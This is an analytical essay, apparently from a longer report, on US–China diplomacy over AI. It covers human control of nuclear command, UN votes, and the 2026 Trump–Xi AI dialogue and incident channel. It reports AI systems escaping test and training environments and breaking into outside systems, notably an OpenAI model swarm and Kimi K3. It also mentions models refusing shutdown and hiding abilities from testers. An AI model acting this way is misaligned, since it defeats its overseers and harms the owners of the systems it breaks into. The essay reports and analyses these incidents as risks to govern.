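AI used outside nuclear command could also help start a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons and AI that advises commanders create new ways for a conflict to escalate. For example, if an autonomous drone attacked a base with both nuclear and conventional missiles, the other side might think the attack was meant to destroy its nuclear forces. Chinese and American experts have long had similar worries about the speed of combat. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars write about a battlefield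 "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control.

### From the 2022 pledge to Lima

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France became the first to make the promise that Eric Schmidt's commission had sought from Russia and China. In a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, they promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

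On 2 May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* quotes him calling the American commitment "clear and strong".

Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

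China had been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States because its arsenal is much smaller. It preferred to talk about a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which China has made but the United States hasn't. In July 2024 it suspended the arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, at a summit in South Korea on military AI, about sixty countries endorsed a document that repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. China attended the summit but didn't endorse the document.

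Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government included the commitment in its own account of the meeting, so the evidence for it isn't only American. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the statement as an echo of the 2022 paper, but it is much narrower. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in nuclear command. The narrower wording may have made it easier for Xi to agree. He was also making a joint statement as an American president's equal, rather than signing a text that Western governments had written.

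The Arms Control Association's fact sheet quotes several governments' promises, which differ in what they cover.

| Who made the promise | What people should control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress, defence law for 2025 | The "execution of decisions by the President" |
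| China, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| Trump administration, May 2026 | "Informing and executing the President's decisions", "in all cases" |

"Informing" is the most important word in the table, because a government that takes it seriously has to keep people involved in early warning and analysis, where Petrov worked. The wording Biden and Xi chose would allow software to produce the warning, the analysis and the list of options, as long as a person made the final choice.

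China's 2025 promise, made in an arms control white paper (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), sounds broad but doesn't specify what control involves. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds little clarity about what governments mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". Even the broader promises are therefore hard to break, because nobody has agreed what would violate them.

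### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed that the UN General Assembly address AI in nuclear command for the first time. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce misleading results, with "serious and catastrophic outcomes". It demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. It also urged them to tell other countries voluntarily how they were carrying this out. The resolution isn't legally binding, and Mexico told delegates that it cost nothing and set up no new process (UN, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

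The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States opposed the resolution even though the text approvingly cited what Biden and Xi had said in Lima.

The United States, Britain and France explained their vote in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the next sentence they repeated their 2022 promise. The complaint was more than an excuse, because some countries without nuclear weapons shared it. Japan abstained for much the same reason. Switzerland thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to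 a transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), but it voted in favour, which shows that a government could regret the missing benefits and still support the resolution.

Russia called the resolution premature. Its delegate said governments hadn't agreed on what AI or human control meant, so any promises would be speculative. He thought nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on their forces. India said humans would make its decisions on nuclear use, but that a whole technology "should not be stigmatized". China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS.

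Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear-armed states, which did not support it anyway. Those states may have objected more to who was making the request than to its content. Unlike a promise between Biden and Xi, which concerned only the two of them, a resolution gave more than a hundred other countries a reason to ask questions every year, and the Assembly had put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

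The American vote on a broader resolution about military AI supports this explanation. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but against this one. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American delegates objected to a path towards "a global governance regime" for AI. Russia also voted no. China was not among the five countries that voted against or the five that abstained, according to a UN press release.

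Both governments have also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to fear of losing a technical lead and fear of writing rules with countries like China. The second fear can't be absolute, since Biden agreed with Xi on a rule for nuclear command.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

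Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. AI was already the subject of a new dialogue between their governments. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", meaning AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

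If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi went much further than Biden and Xi. Most military decisions have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the agreement would cover some of the ways AI could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

The Chinese evidence is much weaker. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only a general call to keep AI under human control, which Xi had been making since at least July, and nothing about military decisions. China may have left the agreement out because it was informal, or because its armed forces hadn't approved the wording. Alternatively, Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Reuters reported that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories, and Bessent was presenting the agreement as one of the main ones.

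Bessent's wording also varied during the interview. He began with "any" military decision, then narrowed the ban on autonomy to "major" actions, and later said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. That last version would allow an officer to launch a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets. Until both governments publish the same sentence, as they did in 2024, Bessent's statement is evidence of what the Trump administration wants people to think it agreed to.

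Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, in the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date.

AI is not among the declaration's subjects in Reuters' report, which The Korea Times published as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), or in Xinhua's list, which includes UN reform, energy, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk. Putin did raise AI at the summit and, according to Xiong (2026) in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, offered to work with the other two on governing it. But the three largest nuclear powers don't seem to have included the one limit on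 AI that two of them had already accepted when they wrote down what they agreed about nuclear war.

### Russia's position

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. In comments on an earlier UN resolution about military AI, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them.

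The objection is reasonable, since SIPRI and the Arms Control Association also criticize the lack of definitions. But the Assembly, in Mexico's resolution, called for work on "common understandings" of human control, which could have settled some of those definitions. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss this only among themselves, but the Arms Control Association found no active talks between those powers on how to put the principle into practice.

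Russia also has systems that make its promise hard to interpret. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, to order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Russia has since developed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo. According to the American delegation, Russia tested it while the UN committee was meeting in 2025. Someone would presumably order a Poseidon to set off, but it might then travel a long way with nobody on board. Under the loose wording that governments use, Russia might be right to call both systems human-controlled.

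### Why the limit was cheap

Biden and Xi gave up very little by making their promise in Lima, because both already wanted to make the decision to use nuclear weapons themselves. Few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, and the Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army. A country is usually better off keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever its rival does. In the race to build frontier models, however, a country that slows its AI research while its rival speeds up may lose its lead. Perry World House, at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own.

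Governments don't inevitably want human control over nuclear weapons. One that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might want retaliation to happen automatically, which was the idea behind Perimeter. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need a similar system because new weapons were shortening the time to respond, though their proposal was unpopular.

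The promise also left both militaries free to keep using and developing AI for early warning, intelligence, target planning and protecting command networks. Neither had to cancel a programme or remove any software.

Finally, nobody checks whether either country keeps its commitment. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that governments recognise how hard it would be to verify limits on AI and rely partly on limits they set for themselves. The methods for verifying a slowdown in AI development wouldn't help much here, because they detect large computing centres, and a program that sorts radar data could run on a fairly small computer inside a bunker. An inspector would have to see the software itself, and showing it to a rival could reveal how to fool it.

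### The case that the promise matters

Promises that require little of governments can still be useful, and this one has lasted. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, but in May 2026 his administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", including for the information that reaches the president. The idea has also spread to India and Pakistan, which were not party to the Lima agreement but have made similar statements.

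The votes against Mexico's resolution are also some evidence that non-binding statements matter. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers opposed the resolution because they worried about the expectations it might create. If they had thought it was meaningless, they could have voted for it and ignored it.

Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement before the Lima meeting, call it a valuable first step. A public promise may have the most effect inside a government. If an officer in 2030 proposes letting software order retaliation, a colleague can object that the president has ruled it out. The objection would carry some weight in Washington, where Congress has put a version of the promise into law. It is harder to know whether anyone in the Chinese military could raise it.

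The promise could also become more valuable as China's forces change. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which leaves plenty of time to check a warning. The Pentagon reports that China is now building the means to fire back before enemy missiles land. If so, Chinese officers will have only minutes to decide, as American and Russian officers do, and may be more tempted to hand part of the work to AI. Automatic launch was probably easier to rule out in 2024 than it would be once a system for it existed.

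### Making human control mean something

Several experts want governments to turn the principle into specific safeguards, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends. Kimball, whose list is the most detailed, wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, preferably binding, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop an AI system from taking a step towards nuclear use. He also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

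Governments would find some of these measures much harder to accept than others. Regular reports would be easy, since each government could choose what to include. Firebreaks would be more useful, but no country could easily show a rival that it had installed one. Independent audits would mean letting outsiders see some of a state's most secret systems, and it's hard to imagine Russia, China or the Pentagon agreeing to that.

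Kimball's most useful idea, though it has little to do with AI, is that the nuclear powers should stop planning for a rapid counterattack. A president who didn't have to decide before the reported missiles landed could wait to find out whether they existed, so a false alarm from an AI system would be much less dangerous. The change would also have a military drawback, because planners fear losing land-based missiles that they don't fire in time. A government that made the change because it distrusted automated warnings would clearly be accepting that drawback to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

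Perry World House is more optimistic about limits on AI itself. In November 2026 it announced a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept. It argues that armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even if AI models change every few months. American and Chinese experts can also work on definitions without waiting for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

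### What it suggests about wider AI risks

The Lima statement is evidence that rivals can sometimes admit an AI risk in front of each other. Biden and Xi implied that AI in their own forces could be dangerous enough to need a limit, and neither seems to have lost anything by it. Trump kept the promise, though he might have been expected to call it a concession to China.

The agreement on nuclear command is much weaker evidence that the two governments would accept limits on frontier models. A leader can promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons simply because software makes mistakes, without believing that an AI system might resist shutdown or pursue goals of its own, and without asking any company to delay a product. The promise meets the fourth degree of acknowledgement, a limit shared with the rival, without meeting the third, bearing a cost.

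When Mexico asked the nuclear powers to publish policies that most of them already claimed to have, none of them voted for the request, which shows how little they are willing to commit to. On that record, Washington and Beijing might well agree that no AI system should be allowed to approve its own release, since neither wants that anyway. They would probably be less willing to promise to stop training models above a certain level, because both want those models.

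## What did the two governments concede in their 2026 AI talks?

Before 2026, the promise about nuclear weapons was the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. In 2026 the two governments began to discuss frontier models as well. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but neither government promised to limit what its companies build.

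### From Beijing to the trade talks in New York

On 19 May, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo talked about developing AI and governing it better, but he didn't mention any risk.

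The two governments had held no official AI talks since Geneva in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found this gap remarkable given that incidents involving frontier systems were becoming more common. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem but might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

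The weeks before the meeting were tense. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. A day later, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was about to lead the American side of the talks, had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

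US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not up for discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent called the discussions "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations. In the Global Times summary, the ministry's spokesperson covered tariffs, a trade council and an investment council, and included one sentence on AI (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

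Leaving AI to trade officials was a change from 2024, when the United States sent technical experts to Geneva and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the 2026 talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

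In 2026 both governments held their AI talks through senior economic officials who already met regularly. These officials can get a leader's attention, which a technical expert often can't. But they aren't AI specialists, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about model safety. The choice of officials could also affect how long the dialogue lasts, since the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, which Asia Society attributes mainly to who staffed it.

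### What the leaders announced in Washington

Xi raised AI twice on 24 September. At the welcoming ceremony, he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and that AI development must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). The Chinese text uses 管控 for "manage", which also means "control", so it is slightly firmer than the English. But Xi did not repeat 失控 ("loss of control"), the blunter term he had used in Shanghai in July.

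In the talks that followed, Xi proposed that the two sides discuss AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent its misuse. He also said the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This was probably a complaint about the chip controls, which he did not name.

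Trump's reply is more surprising because eleven days earlier, in Ireland, he had dismissed warnings about AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he stressed the need to keep talking about AI and described it as a technology that bears on the future of humanity. But that description could reflect excitement as easily as fear, and Xinhua had a reason to show him agreeing with Xi.

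Each government then published its own list of the summit's results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the next day. The table compares the lines on AI, with the American wording as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

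| Subject | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders supposedly agreed to use | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

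The lines are so alike that officials presumably negotiated the wording. The dialogue and the channel are therefore much better established than the supposed agreement on "super intelligence", a term the Chinese government left out of its list. Xinhua listed AI seventh of eight items, between cooperation on drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

According to the same Xinhua report, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This could matter in an AI crisis. If a runaway program damaged a military network, officers from the two countries might need to talk before any civilian had worked out what had happened.

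The US government was careful not to promise more. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed public account of the talks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to set up the channel so that either could promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*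 (2026), which summarises the prepared text.

Two days later he told the Heritage Foundation that Chinese models were dangerous. The two speeches are compatible, since a government has more reason to want warnings about models it considers dangerous. But he adjusted his emphasis to his audience, stressing shared risks to people who work on relations with China and the dangers of Chinese models to conservatives.

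Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's "security risks" and ensure that it always remained under human control, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. "Security" almost certainly translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", so he may have meant both. Trump, in the same account, asked for more cooperation in areas "such as farm products, energy and super intelligence". He seems to have seen AI mainly as an area for business.

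The claim that the leaders went further is poorly supported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither the guardrails nor the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day.

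It is unclear whether the dialogue held the session due in November. The session was still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of that meeting mentions no session or results. A short conversation between officials in Shenzhen would have met the deadline on both lists, so whether it took place matters less than whether anyone has since written rules for the incident channel.

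### How the incident channel would work

The channel is meant to let one government give the other urgent information about a dangerous AI incident. Suppose an agent escapes during testing at a Chinese company and spreads through the computers of American hospitals. American investigators trace it to China and suspect an attack by the Chinese state. A Chinese official could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, and to say which servers and passwords the agent was using so that the Americans could shut it out.

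A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, also warned that people could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considered a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, including a way to communicate about incidents.

One difficulty is that a government behind a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. Suppose ten Chinese AI systems break into American networks, two by accident and eight on orders. If Beijing reports both accidents but also passes off four of the deliberate attacks as accidents, only two of its six messages are true, and American officials would be right to distrust any one of them.

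A government that wants its attack to succeed has little reason to warn the victim before the damage is done, so an early message with technical details is much more believable than an excuse made after investigators have found the culprit. The channel would therefore be most useful if both sides used it before they fully understood what had gone wrong.

The AI channel is comparable to a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow undertook to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement specified which events to report, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained what would trigger a message on the AI channel or what the message would contain.

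Whether recent incidents would require an alert depends on how the governments define an incident. According to Stan, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Anthropic's four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems might not meet that standard, but at least some of them might be "serious incidents" as Bessent described them in November. Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment in Britain, so the British probably knew about it before Beijing did. If the attacker who broke into South Korean banks did use a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek may not have known.

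Open-weight models are a particular problem for the channel. A company can see much of what people do with a model it runs on its own servers, but not what they do with published weights on their own computers. Because the leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, American companies would probably have more incidents to report, even if the two countries' models were equally dangerous. American officials might come to resent making most of the reports.

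Before either government could warn the other about an AI incident, engineers would have to notice it and persuade their managers to report it to the government. Officials would then have to decide, perhaps overnight, whether to inform a rival. The American government relies largely on companies to detect and report incidents voluntarily. China has guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but a local official might hesitate to report bad news to superiors.

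EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Cybersecurity agencies seem better suited than the Treasury to running a round-the-clock emergency desk. The governments would also need to decide whether the recipient had to reply, whether it could share the warning with companies, and whether the sender had to shut down the system involved.

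Even a well-designed hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings might make such refusals less likely, because officials would know whom they were calling. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for making a habit of talking before an emergency.

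### Comparing tests before release

The planned exchange on testing could make models safer even if no emergency ever happened. Bessent promised only to share "best practices", which doesn't commit either country to run joint tests, share results or make its companies test anything. The two countries could still learn a good deal from each other.

Both countries have had trouble keeping models inside test environments, for example, so an American laboratory might learn from how a Chinese one fixed the problem. They could also compare ways to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers, which China's own standards committee says has already happened. Neither side would have to rely on the other's claims, since researchers could try a suggested method on their own models.

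Tests for hacking or biological weapons would be harder to share. A detailed test of whether a model can hack into a power station partly reveals how to do it. The tests that decide which American models count as "covered frontier models" are classified, and officials are unlikely to show them to China. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to pass without making it safer.

American AI testing is voluntary and focuses on hacking, while Chinese testing is required for public services and focuses on forbidden content. If each government only described its existing practice, both might learn little about loss of control.

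An exchange about testing "before release" would also miss models that a company uses only internally, the same gap that China's registration rules have.

It is also unclear how firmly Beijing has agreed to the exchange. Bessent said the two sides "expect" to hold it, but the Chinese accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings include nothing so specific. The idea does have some support among Chinese experts, since the Tsinghua scholar recommended technical exchanges on safety evaluation.

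### Which risks each side named

Xi named misuse, abuse and unspecified "security risks", and he repeatedly called for human control. Bessent named serious incidents and misunderstandings between the two countries. According to Xinhua's September account, Trump said only that AI bears on humanity's future. In the published accounts of the talks, none of the three mentioned pathogens, self-improving models or human extinction.

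Both governments have been more specific about these dangers at home. The US AI Action Plan discusses biological weapons, and the Chinese regulator's experts described models that refused to shut down. Diplomats tend to choose general words because they are easier to agree on, and a detailed list would also have invited each side to ask the other for details. The negotiators may therefore know about these dangers even though they didn't list them.

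Bessent came closest to saying that his own country's systems could cause serious harm. An arrangement for each nation to report incidents "involving its models" makes sense only if American models might have such incidents. Beijing accepted the same possibility when it agreed to the channel, but less openly, because its list refers to "AI incidents" without specifying whose AI. Xi was vaguer still, saying that people must control AI without suggesting that a Chinese company might fail to do so.

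The omissions are partly predictable. The Chinese accounts leave out the testing exchange, which would raise questions about how China tests its own models. The AI items on the American list include no commitment to human control, though Bessent added one in November. Both governments also left chips out of what they published about AI in September.

### Chips and the talks

The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also says the meeting took place amid new friction over American chip restrictions. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that progress was easier on agricultural trade than on AI or chips.

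The new restrictions made it harder to answer Lizzi Lee's question about what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington limited China's computing power. An American official could reply that a country with dangerous models should have fewer chips. But the timing suggests that the Trump administration was willing to risk some goodwill in the AI talks to protect its lead. It wasn't risking much, because Xi welcomed Trump warmly anyway.

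China seems to have wanted more from an AI dialogue than chips. It accepted one in September that left them out, and it called for closer coordination in November after Washington had tightened the controls. This behaviour is equally consistent with some real interest in avoiding accidents and with the motive Geopolitechs described in the earlier talks, a wish to keep the whole relationship stable. China may still ask for chips later, and Brookings lists the controls among the issues the two sides need to address to put the dialogue on the right path.

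### How much the talks cost

The United States proposed to tell China about serious incidents involving American models, and China accepted within days, although American agencies had just accused Chinese companies of theft. A year and a half earlier, in 2025, the same administration's vice president had told foreign governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The two governments published nearly the same words after the 2026 talks, whereas they had left Geneva in 2024 without a joint statement. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

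Neither government has had to give anything up. No company has to delay a model, spend more on safety or report an incident because of the talks. Because the governments have not defined an incident, either could stay silent after a serious one and still claim to have kept its word. The talks might even reduce the pressure for rules, since leaders can point to them when voters ask about AI risk.

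The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Bessent said that their relationship now defines relations between the two countries, and Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The next American president may not keep a dialogue whose name uses Trump's own term for AI.

The talks are a sensible first step, but so far they are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. A government that privately thought the danger was nonsense could have agreed to all of this to please the other side or calm the markets. The first real warning, such as a government's report that one of its own models had escaped, would be better evidence. Such a report would reveal a failure and perhaps something about the model's abilities, which a government that wasn't concerned would have little reason to disclose.

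The two governments reached the first degree on the scale of acknowledgement by naming AI risks together, though they avoided the most catastrophic ones. The incident channel implies the second degree, because it rests on the premise that each country's own models could cause serious trouble. The talks did not reach the third degree, because neither government sacrificed anything. Nor did they reach the fourth, because a promise to warn a rival doesn't limit anything, and only Bessent has described the agreement on military decisions in any detail.

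Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would probably have to come from the two leaders' private meeting. They will also have to discuss the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, leaving less time for AI. Naming the officials who would answer the incident channel would take them little time and make the September agreement easier to use.

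## Is admitting the risk treated as strategic weakness?

The first government to use the incident channel will have to tell its main rival that one of its AI models has gone wrong, and its officials may worry about looking weak. That worry could mean several things, each of which would leave different evidence.

### How an admission could hurt

If a government admits that AI could cause a catastrophe, a rival might conclude that the country is about to hold back, and push ahead to take advantage. The rival might instead dismiss the warning as a trick and ignore any later ones too. At home, the leader's opponents might call the admission soft.

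| Possible cost | What one would expect to see if leaders feared it |
|---|---|
| The rival exploits the expected restraint | Leaders are franker in private than in public, admit risks mainly when the rival does too, and say less as their lead shrinks |
| The rival suspects a trick | The rival's officials attack the speaker's motives, even when their own experts describe the same danger |
| Opponents at home call it soft | Critics bring up the rival, and politicians with a tough reputation speak more freely than others |

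Whether a rival would exploit an admission depends on what it wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, China races whatever it expects America to do, so an American admission of fear doesn't affect its choice. In an assurance game, the admission helps because China prefers restraint if it expects American restraint. The admission does harm in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both would rather swerve than crash, so a driver who admits to being scared encourages the other to keep going.

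The worked example on racing becomes a game of chicken if the danger is high enough. Suppose a Chinese victory is worth 0.5 to America, and the chance of catastrophe when both countries race is 40% instead of 20%. America then does better to slow down if China races (0.63 against 0.54) and to race if China slows down (0.8775 against 0.855). If China sees its own choice the same way, each government wants the other to believe that it will never slow down. A government that privately thought the danger was very high would then have the strongest reason to hide that belief, so outsiders can learn little from a government's bluster about what its leaders believe.

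The record since 2023 gives only modest support to the idea that governments keep quiet about the risk for fear of being exploited. Both governments have described the dangers more specifically in documents for their own specialists than in talks with each other, but this is weak evidence of concealment because the documents are public and each side's analysts read the other's. Officials also didn't become quieter as the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. The Trump administration introduced its testing order while Chinese models were catching up, and China's regulator published its frankest framework while the American president was calling the danger a hoax, so it wasn't waiting for Washington to acknowledge the risk first.

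Fully private conversations are harder to judge because governments keep the records closed for decades. The little that has come out of Biden's White House shows officials speaking more bluntly in private about beating China, but it doesn't show them hiding alarm about AI.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

In autumn 2026, two American companies made admissions that governments had mostly avoided, and they also slowed down. Their leaders risked the same reactions from Beijing and from critics at home that government leaders would.

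Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, recounted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, in which a swarm of OpenAI models escaped from a training environment and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, thereby admitting that the kind of system his own company builds could cause enormous harm.

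Amodei also committed Anthropic, regardless of what others did, to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Altman slowed OpenAI's development too. He wrote that no American competitive pressure could justify recklessness, which was unusual for the head of a leading AI company because competitive pressure is the companies' main excuse.

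Neither man proposed to stop. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

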